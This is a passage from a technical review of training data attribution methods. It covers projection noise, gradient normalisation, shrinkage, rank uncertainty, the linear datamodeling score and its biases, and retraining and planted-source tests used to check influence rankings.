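| Error from treating the model as linear | up to ‖β\*‖²/n | up to ‖β\*‖/n |
| Score after projection | (‖β\*‖²/n)(k/d) | (‖β\*‖/n)√(k/d) |

The error from linearisation can be as large as the influence being estimated, so the scores are poor estimates of the size of an example's influence and can put examples of similar influence in the wrong order. But an identical example still scores higher than an independent one by a factor of about ‖β\*‖. A further approximation, which avoids refitting the model without each example, adds very little error.

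Projection weakens this separation because it multiplies the large scores by k/d and the small ones by √(k/d), which is closer to 1. The ratio of large to small scores becomes ‖β\*‖√(k/d). If ‖β\*‖ is 10, the ratio is 10 without projection, 5 when k is d/4, and 1 when k is d/100, where a copy of the query no longer stands out. Averaging scores over M models with independent projections helps as much as multiplying k by M.

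Scores can overlap a lot even when their typical sizes differ. In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th-percentile score for identical examples by the 95th-percentile score for independent ones. The ratio was 1.66 for true influence, 1.42 with 150 projected dimensions, 1.11 with 100, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. They treat a ratio above 1 as clear separation. Even then, the top 5% of independent documents in a corpus of a million, about 50,000, could all rank above some copies of the query.

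The order was tested on real images by fitting a logistic regression with 1,800 parameters to CIFAR-10 and ranking 100 training images for each of 100 test images. The rankings were compared with the results of refitting the model, leaving out each training image in turn.

| Score | Correct first place, of 100 queries | Correct top three in order | Top-10 overlap | Top-50 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
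| No projection | 75 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 1,350 dimensions | 68 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 900 dimensions | 44 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 450 dimensions | 26 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

A random ranking would, on average, get first place right for one query and have overlaps of 0.10 for the top ten and 0.50 for the top 50. Even the smallest projection therefore kept some information about the top ten, but its top-50 overlap was barely better than chance.

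The main theorems apply only when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, as this one does. Large language models usually have far more parameters than training documents. Tong and colleagues outline an extension to such models that adds a penalty on large parameters. Projection shrinks the scores in the same way there, but they don't prove the full result. The projections they tested also kept at least a tenth of the dimensions, while projecting the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model to 4,096 numbers keeps less than one in a million. The reassuring part of their theory is therefore weak support for a language-model ranking. It also concerns telling near-copies from unrelated text, while most users also want to know which of several related documents mattered more.

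### Dividing by gradient length

If noise is proportional to gradient length, dividing each score by that length makes the noise equal across examples. Suppose the noisy 1% in the worked example have gradients three times as long as the rest. After division, about 32 examples outscore the influential one in a single run, and practically none do after averaging four runs, the same as when all examples had equal noise.

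*RelatIF* (2020) divides the influence function by the length of H⁻¹v, the parameter change that the example would cause. Ordinary influence functions tended to return atypical or misclassified examples unrelated to the query, while the corrected scores returned examples more specific to it. Chang and colleagues correct the gradients for curvature and then scale each to length 1. They found this normalisation critical for searching a full pretraining corpus.

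Liu and Yang instead reduce the weight of individual tokens with large gradients, so that one unusual token can't dominate a long document. This improved accuracy at finding the source of leaked information over the best existing influence functions, by 21% to 74% when the model repeated training text and by 3% to 46% when it had to reason from the text. These tests measure whether a method finds a known source, but not whether it predicts the effect of removing that source.

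Dividing by gradient length can push down influential examples, because long gradients can also mean large influence. In the worked example, a noisy example with a true influence of 9 would drop to 3, and about 1,350 examples without influence would outscore it. If part of the error doesn't depend on gradient length, division also amplifies that part for examples with short gradients. An error with a standard deviation of 1 grows to 5 when the gradient has a length of 0.2. Documents that the model already predicts almost perfectly have short gradients, so they could rise to the top by accident. *RelatIF* suggests that someone with a dataset full of spurious samples may want to see both the corrected and uncorrected rankings. This seems sensible in general, because an example that ranks high on both is a safer choice than one that ranks high only after the correction.

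### Thresholds and shrinkage

Soft thresholding, the last step of TRAK, lowers scores by a fixed amount τ and discards the small ones. In the theory of Tong and colleagues, a suitable τ removes the scores of independent examples and keeps those of near-copies. Thresholding can shorten a ranking but can't correct the order at the top. In the worked example with even noise, a threshold of 5 would remove nearly all the false scores. With uneven noise, about 480 noisy examples would pass the same threshold, and the example with influence 4 would normally be lost.

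Thresholding also assumes that only a few examples matter. Grosse and colleagues concluded that many sequences collectively produced the completions they studied. If a thousand documents each have an influence of 0.5, together they matter far more than a single document with an influence of 4, but a threshold of 3 would remove almost all of them.

Shrinkage multiplies a score by the share of its variance that is signal:

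estimated influence = score × s²/(s² + σᵢ²)

s² is the variance of the true influences, and σᵢ² is the noise variance of example i. The shrunken score is the best estimate of the true influence when both the influences and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero. Shrinking corrects the inflated sizes and leaves the order unchanged if all examples are equally noisy, but it can change the order if they aren't. For example, if s² is 1, an example whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 keeps half its score, and one whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 keeps a tenth. A score of 4 for the first example shrinks to 2, which ranks it above the second even if the second scored 12, because 12 shrinks to 1.2.

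A noisy example can still have real influence. If its true influence and score are both 10, shrinkage cuts the score to 1 and ranks the example below more than 20,000 quiet examples that have no influence. The formula also shrinks large scores too much when true influences have a heavy tail, because it assumes a bell curve, which makes very large influences nearly impossible.

Noise levels are hard to estimate for individual examples, so standard deviations from five runs are useful for checking a short list but not for re-ranking a million examples. Suppose each example is ranked by its average score divided by its standard error over five runs. The example with influence 4 and noise 1 would score about 8.9, and no other example would come close if the noise levels were known. But with noise levels estimated from the same five runs, about 430 examples without influence would score higher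 because their five scores happened to lie close together. Pooling the estimates over examples with similar gradient lengths avoids most of this problem.

### Learning which parameters to trust

Noise can also vary between parts of the network. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, split the parameters into groups, such as layers, and treat the score aⱼ from each group as a noisy measurement of the true influence I:

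aⱼ = αⱼI + εⱼ

where αⱼ is the group's sensitivity to influence and εⱼ is noise with variance σⱼ², independent between groups. The weighted sum of the group scores has the highest signal-to-noise ratio when each weight is proportional to αⱼ/σⱼ².

Neither αⱼ nor σⱼ is known, so the method learns the weights from the rankings. For each query, it treats the k highest-scoring training examples as provisional positives and adjusts the weights to raise their average score relative to the overall size of the scores. It then recomputes the top k with the new weights and repeats. On GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, the LDS rose from 0.151 to 0.183 for EK-FAC and from 0.127 to 0.146 for TRAK. The gains were largest for methods that don't use curvature. For example, the LDS of the plain gradient dot product rose from 0.114 to 0.239 on ResNet-18, an image classifier.

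To test robustness, artificial noise was added to the group scores while the weights were being learned, and the weights were then evaluated on clean scores. For dot products on a vision transformer, noise with ten times the standard deviation of the scores made almost no difference. The advantage began to disappear at about thirty times. This shows that the weights can be learned from very noisy scores, which makes sense because there are only a few hundred weights and a huge number of scores to average over. It doesn't show that applying the weights makes a noisy ranking reliable, since the final scores had no added noise.

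The choice of k matters on small datasets. On 600 synthetic pictures of Pokémon, weights learned with k = 100 lowered the dot product's LDS from 0.093 to 0.062. The weights can also make the ranking favor one aspect of a picture over another. In another test on the same pictures, weights learned from queries that varied only the subject raised the share of subject sources found in the top ten from 19% to 51%, but lowered the share of style sources from 62% to 31%. This is useful for tracing the subject, but an unnoticed bias in the choice of queries would have a similar effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit biases from the original ranking, which supplies the provisional positives.

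### Reporting a list with its uncertainty

Because any repair can bury some influential examples, it helps to publish the uncertainty along with the order. With several independent sets of scores, one can do this as follows:

1. Average the sets and choose the top k.
2. Draw the same number of sets at random with replacement, average them and rank the examples again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. For each listed example, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.
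4. Report its selection frequency, the share of repetitions in which it was among the top k.

Resampling only five sets understates the standard deviation of the average by about 11%, so the rank intervals will be somewhat too narrow. A simpler check is to count how many of the five original top-20 lists contain each example. If a million examples all had zero influence and their scores had the uneven noise described above, we would expect fewer than one to appear in two or more lists by chance, and about 0.001 in three or more. Appearing in three of the five lists is therefore good evidence against independent noise as the explanation, even for noisy examples.

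Separate intervals can make a comparison between two examples look less certain than it is. Suppose document A scores 5, 7 and 9 in three runs and document B scores 4, 6 and 8. Their ranges overlap, but A scores exactly 1 higher in every run because they share the same errors. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which ranks the input features of a model, recommends calculating the uncertainty of the difference directly for this reason. It also suggests reporting tiers when the full order isn't reliable. For training data, a tier might hold all the documents that reliably outrank the rest, in no particular order.

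Estimating the top example's influence requires correcting for having selected it. The simplest way is to choose the top examples using some of the runs and estimate their scores using the others. The same precaution applies to measures of stability. Panda and colleagues compared f-INE and LESS across three seeds and found f-INE more stable, including among the top-ranked examples. If they used the same three runs to pick those examples, the scores would probably look less stable in a fourth run, because their measure divides by the average score, which selection inflates.

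Zrnic and Fithian's correction uses all the data both to choose the top candidate and to estimate its influence. A standard correction widens every candidate's interval until all the intervals are likely to be correct at once. For a million scores whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the intervals grow from ±2 to ±5.5. Zrnic and Fithian's method focuses on candidates that could plausibly be the best, so the interval is narrower when the winner is far ahead. If the other scores scatter around zero, a top score of 25 gets about ±2, but a top score of 8 could still belong to an example with a true influence of only 2.5. The method also extends to the top k candidates and to inferring which candidate is truly the best.

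### Bias that averaging leaves in place

In the noise model of Vary and colleagues, averaging runs reduces only the random errors. Suppose the errors of the noisy 1% came from the method's approximations and were the same in every run. About 910 examples would then outscore the influential one however many runs we averaged. Those examples would have narrow rank intervals and selection frequencies close to 100%, even though none of them should outrank the influential one.

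Averaging over models can itself introduce a small bias. Tong and colleagues point out that TRAK averages the gradient part of the score and the model's error on the training example separately, then multiplies the averages. If both factors are 1 in one model and 3 in another, the average score is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but TRAK gives 2 × 2 = 4. The difference is the covariance of the two factors, and it doesn't generally vanish with more models. Tong and colleagues show that it affects the size of the scores but not the broad separation between near-copies and unrelated examples.

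A document that ranks first for many unrelated queries is a sign of shared bias. Chang and colleagues found that the top results for factual questions often imitated the question's template instead of containing the fact. To address this, they included gradients from the test questions when estimating curvature. This reduced the weight of the gradient directions that the questions had in common, about 1,000 of the 65,000 compressed directions. Changing the normalisation, damping or projection size can also expose shared bias.

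Agreement between methods is weaker evidence for a ranking than it seems. Liu and colleagues compared the top eight training images for one generated image from each of three datasets and found that the attribution methods differed relatively little. But image encoders that used no information from the generative model also ranked plausible images at the top, so the methods may agree simply because they all rank images that resemble the query highly.

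## Checking scores against retrained models

Averaging over runs makes a ranking more stable but doesn't show whether it is right. The most direct check is to remove some of the training data, retrain, and see whether the output on the query changes as the scores predict. Researchers remove one example, a random half of the data, or the top-ranked examples.

### Removing one example

The leave-one-out test has four steps:

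1. Choose some training examples at random, before looking at their scores.
2. Train R models on the full dataset and R models without each chosen example, and record every model's output on the query.
3. For each example, subtract the average outputs to get its measured effect.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the measured effects and the scores, and average it over queries.

Retraining without a single example is the most literal test of its score, but the example's effect is usually tiny compared with training noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran this test with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The retrained models' outputs varied widely across seeds, and their distribution looked much the same whichever example was missing, so their correlation with the predicted outputs was close to zero. The effect became visible only after averaging over a very large number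 of seeds.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from records of its own attempts at a task, is even noisier because the environment is random too. *RL-IF* describes the signal-to-noise ratio of single records as "extremely low", so for two simulated robots it removes 4,096 records at a time and averages 32 retrainings for each of 100 random subsets. For FrozenLake, a small grid game, it still uses the leave-one-out test, with 256 retraining runs. In that test, TracIn's scores correlated at 0.54 with the measured effects, and the scores from a simplified version of the paper's own method correlated at 0.46. Both figures have a standard error of about 0.16, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

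Matching the seeds removes much of this noise. If the runs with and without an example share their initialisation and batch order, their outputs rise and fall together, and the difference between them has variance

2σ²(1 − r)

where σ² is the training noise of one run and r is the correlation between the matched outputs. With r = 0.99, matched runs need only a hundredth as many repetitions as unmatched ones.

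Li and colleagues used matched seeds to compare LoGra with LoRIF, their own method for storing compressed gradients. For each of 50 seeds, they fine-tuned GPT-2 once on all 1,024 blocks of Wikipedia text and once without each of 50 randomly chosen blocks, for a total of 2,550 runs. When they removed a block, they left its batch one short so that the later batches stayed the same. Over 487 queries, the average effects of removing a block had a rank correlation of 0.36 with LoGra's scores and 0.40 with LoRIF's.

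These runs lasted fewer than 400 steps. In a longer run, small differences have more time to grow, so r falls and matching helps less. The test also gives little evidence about the top of the ranking, because 50 random blocks out of 1,024 include, on average, only one of the top twenty.

### Removing random halves

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK, removes many examples at once so that the effect stands out from the noise:

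1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half of the full dataset.
2. Train R models on each subset Sⱼ, and average their outputs on the query to get f(Sⱼ).
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples it contains.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the outputs.

In symbols, if sᵢ is the score of training example i for query q,

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation, over j = 1, …, M, of Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} sᵢ with f(Sⱼ)

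Papers usually report the LDS averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means that the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they do no better than chance.

Summing the scores assumes that the effects of individual examples can be added together. Park and colleagues point out that most attribution methods already assume this. An influence function, for example, approximates the output as a linear function of the examples' weights, so the effect it predicts for a group is the sum of the effects it predicts for each member.

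If the true effects also add up, an LDS computed as a Pearson correlation over random subsets of a fixed size equals the correlation, over all training examples, between the scores and the true influences. This is because the variance of the summed scores is proportional to the variance of the individual scores, and covariances scale in the same way. A few hundred subsets can therefore estimate a correlation that would otherwise require a leave-one-out test of every example.

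One collection of retrained models also serves every query and every attribution method. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 models. Vary and colleagues trained many more to study the LDS itself:

| Model and data | Subsets | Retrainings per subset | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs | 300 | 40 | 2,000 |
| BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task | 400 | 20 | 2,000 |
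| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 |

They have published the outputs of these 28,000 models, so other researchers can test a new method in the same settings without retraining anything.

### Why the LDS comes out too low

Vary and colleagues show that training noise, attribution noise and the limited number of subsets all pull the LDS towards zero.

Let F(S) be the average output over all possible training runs on subset S. Let σ_F² be the variance of F between subsets, which is the signal, and σ_ε² the variance of the training noise. Averaging R retrainings gives F(S) plus noise with variance σ_ε²/R. If the scores come from separate training runs, this noise is unrelated to them, so the covariance between scores and outputs doesn't change. But the variance of the outputs grows from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

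observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R)

where ν = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio. The number of subsets doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more of them leaves this bias unchanged.

The median ratio is 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for QNLI. CIFAR-10 is probably so much noisier because its models started from random parameters, while each language model started from the same pretrained parameters every time. The table shows how a true correlation of 0.50 would appear at these ratios.

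| Retrainings per subset | CIFAR-10 | GPT-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a given query and set of retrained models, training noise lowers every attribution method's score by the same factor, so it rarely changes which method scores highest. But it distorts comparisons between papers. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score 0.24 with one retraining per subset, while a worse method with a true correlation of 0.35 would score 0.32 with twenty.

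Noise in the attribution scores also lowers the correlation. If the scores have a noise-to-signal ratio of c and one averages E independent sets of them, the correlation is divided by √(1 + c/E). This ratio is the same for summed and individual scores, because their variances are proportional, so c can be estimated from two sets of individual scores. Unlike training noise, attribution noise differs between methods and can change their order. It is also a real defect of the scores. For someone who plans to use scores from a single model, the lower LDS is the relevant one, because it measures the scores they will have.

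The third bias comes from computing a Spearman correlation on few points. If ρ is the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets and τ is Kendall's correlation, the expected result with M subsets is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1)

With four subsets, the calculation gives, on average, 40% of the Spearman correlation (ρ) plus 60% of the Kendall correlation (τ), which is usually smaller. The bias is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where M is the number of subsets. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρ is 0.483 and τ is 0.333, so the bias is −0.09 with 4 subsets and −0.004 with 100.

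For a single query, this bias matters less than random error. With 100 subsets, a correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of nearly 0.08. Averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the random error but not the bias. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, bias was the larger part of the error.

### Correcting the LDS

Vary and colleagues estimate the training noise and subtract it. For one query, the calculation is:

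1. Train at least two models on each subset, with different seeds.
2. For each subset, compute the average output and the variance between its retrainings.
3. Average these variances over the subsets. The result estimates σ_ε².
4. Compute the variance of the average outputs between subsets and subtract σ_ε²/R. The remainder estimates σ_F².
5. Divide the covariance between the average outputs and the summed scores by σ_F and by the standard deviation of the summed scores.
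6. If the estimate of σ_F² is zero or negative, return 0. Otherwise limit the result to the range from −1 to 1.

With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43 and two retrainings per subset, the average outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, in units where σ_F² is 1. A true correlation of 0.50 therefore appears as 0.50/√2.715 = 0.30. Subtracting 1.715 from the variance brings the correlation back to 0.50.

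The result is a Pearson correlation, which Vary and colleagues convert to a Spearman correlation using the arcsine formula for normally distributed data. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and numbers of runs, the average departure from the formula's prediction stayed below 0.006.

The correction also makes better use of a fixed number of retrainings. Without it, every extra retraining per subset reduces the bias but leaves fewer subsets to correlate. Under Vary and colleagues' bounds, the error falls with the cube root of the total number of retrainings at the best compromise between the two, and with the square root when the correction is used. Halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings without the correction and four times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two retrainings per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging twenty without correction.

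The WikiText-2 experiments used the same seeds for every subset, and a seed can shift the output by the same amount on all of them. Such a shift doesn't affect the ranking, so one should subtract each seed's average output before estimating the noise. The experiments also set a minimum for the estimated signal variance, a quarter of the observed variance, to prevent extreme results. With two retrainings, this minimum makes the score too low for any query with a noise-to-signal ratio above 6.

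A separate formula removes the bias from having few subsets. If ρ̂ and τ̂ are the Spearman and Kendall correlations in the sample, the unbiased estimate is

((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂)/(M − 2)

For TRAK on CIFAR-10, using 32 subsets with this correction was as accurate as using 96 without it, and 4 subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2%. However, each subset's output was averaged over 40 retrainings, so 4 subsets still required 160 models. The results were also averaged over 2,000 queries. With 4 subsets, the formula multiplies ρ̂ and its random error by 2.5, so it is much less useful for a single query.

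The headline saving applies to reproducing scores as they are usually published. Many published results use five retrainings per subset and no correction, so a new result is comparable with them only if it has the same bias. Vary and colleagues reproduce that score by estimating the true correlation from two retrainings per subset and dividing it by √(1 + ν/5). This was as accurate as running all five and took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings in total.

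They also predict how much a larger ensemble of scores would help. If K sets of scores have a corrected correlation of ρ_K, then E sets should reach

ρ_E = ρ_K √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E))

For example, if c is 1 and two sets reach 0.40, ten sets should reach 0.47, and the ceiling for any number of sets is 0.49. The forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on all three datasets. A low ceiling is a good reason to look for a better method instead of training more models.

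EK-FAC scores averaged over ten GPT-2 models had an LDS of 0.464 with five retrainings per subset. Removing the training noise at the median ratio would raise this only to about 0.48, so noise isn't the main reason it falls short of 1. The corresponding Pearson correlation is about 0.50, so the summed scores account for about a quarter of the variance between subsets. In the comparison by Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257 on GPT-2, also fine-tuned on WikiText but with batches of 64 instead of 8, among other differences. LDS values from different setups therefore can't be ranked against each other.

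### When effects don't add up

An LDS can fall short of 1 because the scores are wrong, or because no set of individual scores could predict the effects of groups of training examples. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues studied the second possibility in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), using a task designed to have strong interactions between groups. Each question required a small transformer to apply three relations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several groups of training data taught the same relation, so they could replace one another, while groups that taught different relations were useful only together.

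In one experiment, researchers trained models on many combinations of 24 groups of training examples, then fitted formulas to predict the outcome of new combinations. An additive formula, which gives each group a fixed contribution, left 67% of the variance unexplained after 1,024 combinations. A tensor network, a compact formula in which a group's contribution can depend on which others are present, left 7%. Better gradients wouldn't close that gap, because the additive formula was fitted directly to the retraining results. Even ideal additive scores would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the outcomes.

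The errors were also large when the methods predicted the effect of removing every source of one relation, which an auditor might want to know. The additive formula's typical error was 2.7 natural-log units, a factor of about 15 in the probability of the right answer. The best tensor network was off by a factor of about 4.

A smaller example from Heidari and colleagues shows how the LDS can fail even when the scores are correct. Suppose a model succeeds only if its data includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups have the same Shapley value, which is a group's average contribution over all the orders in which the groups can be added. Each value is 1/4, so the values in every pair sum to 1/2. But models trained on {1, 2} or {3, 4} fail, while models trained on any of the other four pairs succeed. The LDS is undefined here because the sums are all equal.

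Interactions seem weaker in ordinary fine-tuning. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on documents linking sports to music, the additive formula explained 58% of the variance between held-out combinations, and a single tensor network explained 67%. On a news-classification task, simpler formulas did better than tensor networks over most of the range of training combinations. But all these experiments concern a few large groups, so they provide less evidence about how individual documents interact in a corpus of millions.

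Redundancy is a particular problem for a test that removes random halves of the data. If any one of fifty documents is enough to teach the model a fact, the chance that a random half leaves out all fifty is about one in 10¹⁵, so every retrained model will still learn the fact. Finding all fifty documents would therefore not raise a method's LDS.

MAGIC's scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly when 1% of the data was removed, but less well for larger removals. This suggests that the effects of individual examples are roughly additive when few are removed. An LDS based on half the dataset may therefore understate how well scores predict the effect of removing a few documents.

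Finally, the LDS is insensitive to errors at the top of the list. Suppose 100,000 training examples have influences that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except for twenty with an influence of 10. If the effects are additive, a method that scores those twenty as zero and the rest correctly has a Pearson correlation of 0.99. A method that scores the twenty correctly and the rest as zero has a correlation of only 0.14, although it is more useful to someone reading the top of the list.

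Wang and colleagues note that the opposite can also happen, because one badly wrong score can sharply lower the LDS. If 10,000 examples have correct scores with a standard deviation of 1 and one more has a false score of 100, that score accounts for half of the variance of the sums and cuts the correlation by about 30%. In a test that removes the top 100 examples, only one of the 100 would be chosen wrongly.

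### Removing the top of the list

The third test uses the ranking in the way a reader would:

1. Remove the k highest-scoring examples for a query or a set of queries, and retrain with several seeds.
2. With the same seeds, retrain without k random examples, and again without the top k from a simpler method.
3. Compare the query's loss, or the model's accuracy, across the three sets of models.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a variant for classifiers called the brittleness test, which counts how many of the top-scoring training examples one must remove before the retrained model's prediction changes. A generated text has no single label to change, so tests on language models usually remove a fixed number of top-scoring examples and measure the retrained model's loss or accuracy.

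In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran this test before using EK-FAC to study how pretraining data affects reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and a 7-billion-parameter model on the reading-comprehension datasets DROP and RACE. In each case they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on 50 validation examples, removed the top k and retrained five times. They compared EK-FAC with random removal and with the gradient dot product at the final checkpoint. They measured GPT-2's performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value is worse.

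| Test | Removed | Random | Dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, perplexity | 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| GPT-2, perplexity | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 500 of 8,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP, accuracy | 1,000 of 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

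Removing the 50 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest did more damage to GPT-2 than removing the dot product's top 300. The evidence for EK-FAC over the dot product is weaker for accuracy. The two methods differ by at most 0.05 in the table, and their reported spreads range from 0.02 to 0.06. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature mattered less in the accuracy experiments because they fine-tuned for only one epoch. The results do show that influence on the loss can identify examples that affect accuracy, even though accuracy, unlike the loss, has no gradient.

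The paper also reports a test of removing the most negatively influential examples from WikiText-2. With random selection, perplexity fell from 27.40 to 24.85 as k rose from 50 to 300. That would be strange if random training data were being removed. It looks more like the result of training only on the k selected examples, as one of the paper's captions suggests. If so, the test is still informative, because 50 examples chosen by EK-FAC gave a perplexity of 25.96, compared with 27.40 for 50 random ones.

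Ruis and colleagues caution that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document, and that removing many can have further effects the scores don't include. They therefore treat a clear drop in accuracy as good evidence for a method, but the lack of one as only weak evidence against it. Their retraining experiments covered only fine-tuning data, because repeating them for the pretraining documents, the paper's main subject, would have taken too much compute.

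Li and colleagues applied the test to a larger dataset, 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text, ranking the blocks separately for each of ten queries. Removing the top 128 blocks, 0.06% of the data, raised GPT-2's perplexity on the query by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGra's. Removing the top 1%, eighteen times as many blocks, raised it only about three times as much, so the influence was concentrated near the top. Removing the bottom 25% lowered perplexity by more than 4 with either method, even though the models then trained for fewer steps, so the negative scores were informative too.

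The same experiment shows that a method's LDS may be a poor guide to the quality of its top-ranked examples. LoRIF had the higher LDS, 0.343 compared with 0.312, but with 128 blocks removed, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods ran from −0.09 to +0.05. For top removals, a difference in LoRIF's favour became clear only at 25% of the data. Li and colleagues, however, found that methods with a higher LDS generally also chose better top examples, measured by how much one training step on those examples helped the query. Several of the methods they compared differ mainly in how heavily they compress gradients, and heavier compression probably harms the whole ranking. LDS may be less closely related to the quality of the top examples when methods make different kinds of error.

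Top-k removal also takes a lot of compute, because every list needs its own retrained models. With two methods, four removal sizes, both ends of the ranking and three seeds, ten queries took 480 retrainings. The same number of retrainings for the LDS would have covered all 487 queries and any number of methods. The LDS is the better use of compute for comparing methods in general, but removing the list and retraining makes more sense for checking one list about one output.

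Even a successful removal doesn't show that every example on the list mattered. If 20 of the top 300 examples cause the whole effect, removing all 300 will give the same result as if each had contributed. Removing ranks 1 to 20, 21 to 100 and 101 to 300 in separate runs, each with a random control of the same size, can narrow down which examples matter.

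## Checking scores when retraining is too expensive

Few people can afford to retrain a large model hundreds of times to check a ranking. Cheaper tests measure something other than the effect of removing data, so a method can do well on any of them and still be bad at predicting the results of retraining.

### Planting the source

Researchers can test a ranking against a known source by inventing a fact, putting it in a document and training a model on that document. When the model answers a question about the fact, a good ranking for that answer should put the document near the top.

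Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can generate synthetic facts for checking scores on models too large to retrain. It scores rankings by recall@k, the share of correct documents found in the first k places, and by the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct document. If three queries each have one correct document, at ranks 1, 4 and 50, recall@10 is 0.67 and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.02)/3 = 0.42. Quirke and colleagues call this test a proxy and report no scores from it.

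A planted document is easy to find if it shares rare names with the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to make a test that matching names couldn't solve. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and continued training nine open models on these articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked each model questions with short answers found in the articles. The candidate documents included "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and much of its wording but leave out or alter the facts that answer the questions. They also disguised some questions, for example by putting them inside a role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

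The strongest of eleven text-search methods placed a valid source in the top ten for 37.3% of responses. A ranker trained on pairs of responses and documents reached 52.2%. A method that combines text similarity with the model's internal activations, without such training, reached 42.3%. These results show that the task is hard for text search, but not whether gradients would do better, because the comparison included no gradient-based method.

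In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues made over 18,000 models by fine-tuning a pretrained image generator, each on one picture of an object or a small set of pictures in one style. They call these pictures exemplars, and the test is to find them among a million random images from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Image encoders that use no information about the generator had a recall@10 of 0.19 to 0.55 for objects and 0.17 to 0.23 for styles, where chance is about 0.00001.

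The exemplar is never the only cause of the generated image. If a model tuned on a photograph of a bird draws that bird in charcoal, it must have learned about charcoal from its pretraining images, but the benchmark counts those images as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as noise in the labels. An attribution method might also raise its score by learning to tell two image collections apart, because the object exemplars come from ImageNet and the other candidates from LAION. The researchers avoided using LAION images as negative examples when they trained their own encoders, to keep them from learning this shortcut, but the test still mixes the two collections.

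They also checked whether success on this benchmark carries over to larger fine-tuning sets, using unrelated photographs from MS-COCO. Across encoders, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.85 with one photograph, 0.89 with ten and 0.79 with a hundred, but only 0.10 with a thousand. A method's success at finding a few exemplars is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model trained on millions of images.

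### Stating a fact and causing an answer

In planted-source tests, a method scores well if it finds a document that states the fact. But a different document may have caused the output, or the output may have no single cause.

The DataDignity models, for instance, were trained on several versions of each article. Any version that preserves the facts counts as a correct find, but an accurate leave-one-out score for each could be close to zero because the other versions can replace it. The anti-documents, which also seem to have been part of the training text, create the opposite problem. An anti-document could make the right answer more likely by strengthening the model's association between a name and its topic, and a method that correctly detected this influence would lose points.

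Li and colleagues distinguish their test from influence methods, which they describe as addressing "a complementary causal question about training dynamics". Their test suits an auditor who needs a document to cite or inspect, but someone deciding which documents to delete needs evidence about causes.

A copy of the model that was trained without the planted documents is a useful control. If the copy gives the same answer, the planted documents probably weren't needed for it, and the query should be left out of the test. Computing the attribution scores on the copy also helps. If the planted documents rank just as high there, the method is detecting a resemblance between the texts, since the copy learned nothing from those documents.

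### Training the finished model further

When only the final model is available, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* proposes further training as the reference. Starting from the finished parameters, one continues training on all the data, and separately on all the data except example z. The reference score is

a(z) = E[L(q; θ without z)] − E[L(q; θ with all data)]

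where L(q; θ) is the query's loss after further training and E averages over random data orders. The second term removes the change that extra training would have caused anyway, which can be large because most networks stop before reaching a minimum.

On some datasets this subtraction left a bias that varied between epochs. The main experiments instead subtract the average result over all the examples left out. The resulting scores always average zero, so they show which tested examples matter more than others, but not whether a typical example helps or harms.

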